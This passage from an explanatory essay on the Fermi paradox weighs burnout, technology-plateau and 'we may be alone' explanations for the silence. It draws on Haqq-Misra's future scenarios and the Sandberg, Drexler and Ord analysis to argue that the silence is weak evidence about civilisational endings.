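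The step from cities to civilisations is the weakest part of this theory. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, note that even cities don't all scale the same way. In India, crime rises more slowly than population, with an average $\beta$ of 0.87. They also argue that Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, which Wong and Bartlett cite as collapses, failed only locally, and that their resources and knowledge passed to neighbouring societies. Governments can also learn from one another's crises, so some civilisations might keep growing. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their idea. Even if it is right, burnout and awakening both produce silence, so we can't tell from the silence which is more common.

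### Plateaus that nobody would notice

Corbet proposes that technology everywhere levels off not far above our own. A limit set by physics has one advantage over the other explanations because it would apply to every civilisation, whatever its members wanted. But a low limit doesn't by itself prevent expansion. A probe as fast as NASA's New Horizons would cross the galaxy in about 3.6 billion years, which is less than the galaxy's age.

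Corbet therefore adds boredom and fear as reasons to stop exploring. A civilisation might send out probes, find that its neighbours had much the same technology, and stop because further discoveries were not worth the risk of the probes becoming dangerous. For example, if the galaxy had 100,000 civilisations and each lost interest after meeting 100 others, each would explore only about 0.1% of the galaxy. Corbet admits that this may be the weakest part of the argument, since it requires every civilisation to stop. Finding a single powerful alien beacon or giant structure around a star would be enough to disprove the proposal.

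A civilisation could also stop growing at a much higher level and still be hard to see. Haqq-Misra and colleagues constructed ten futures for Earth, five of which have stopped growing after 1,000 years, with populations from 400 million to 40 billion. In two of these five, and in one future that is still growing, people or machines have spread across most of the solar system, but Earth's air is as it was before farming. An astronomer who studied only the gases in that air would find signs of life but not of industry.

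Only one of the ten futures has fast growth, at 0.98% a year. In it, AI systems have left Earth and begun to build structures around the Sun. The growth figures assume that energy use per person never changes, so they reflect only the population that the scenarios' creators chose and don't show that people would choose to stop growing while AI would not. In a 2025 follow-up, Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn that all ten futures start from today's Earth and may have little in common with alien civilisations.

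### Why the silence may say little about endings

All of these explanations assume that other civilisations have existed. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that we may well be alone. Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the share of habitable planets where life begins and the time a civilisation remains detectable. The paradox arises when they treat their best guess for each factor as certain.

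Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to the middle value, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and an empty one would be almost impossible. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because several factors can be low at once.

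The real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how often life begins. Using ranges based on current science, Sandberg and colleagues find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before considering that we have seen no sign of other civilizations. The chance rises to 53% if the evidence is only that nearby stars have no detectable signals, and to 99.6% if it is that nobody has settled the galaxy.

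Life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that it begins easily, because when every step succeeds in time, even the hardest ones will have gone quickly. Hanson gives the example of a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The three hardest normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, those three take on average about 12, 14 and 14 minutes.

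How much our failure to see other civilisations should change a forecast depends on the chance that we are alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilisations are so rare that we would see none in any case and, independently, a 1% chance that some ending stops every civilisation before it spreads. Suppose also that if civilisations are common, only such an ending can explain why we see none. Under these assumptions, seeing none raises the chance of a universal ending from 1% to only about 2%, because rarity is a much likelier explanation. If we knew that civilisations were common, seeing none would raise it to 100%.

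Sandberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their full model. The silence greatly lowers their estimate of how often life begins but hardly changes their estimate of how long civilisations last, so they call the silence "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct. This result depends on the great uncertainty about the early steps. It could change if scientists narrowed that uncertainty to less than seven orders of magnitude, for instance after finding life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth.

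Such a discovery would make a future ending more likely but would not show which one. We would see no alien technology whether the cause was extinction, satisfaction, a deliberate halt or an AI that doesn't spread through the galaxy. Seeing none would be evidence only against futures in which people or AI systems usually fill the galaxy with visible technology.
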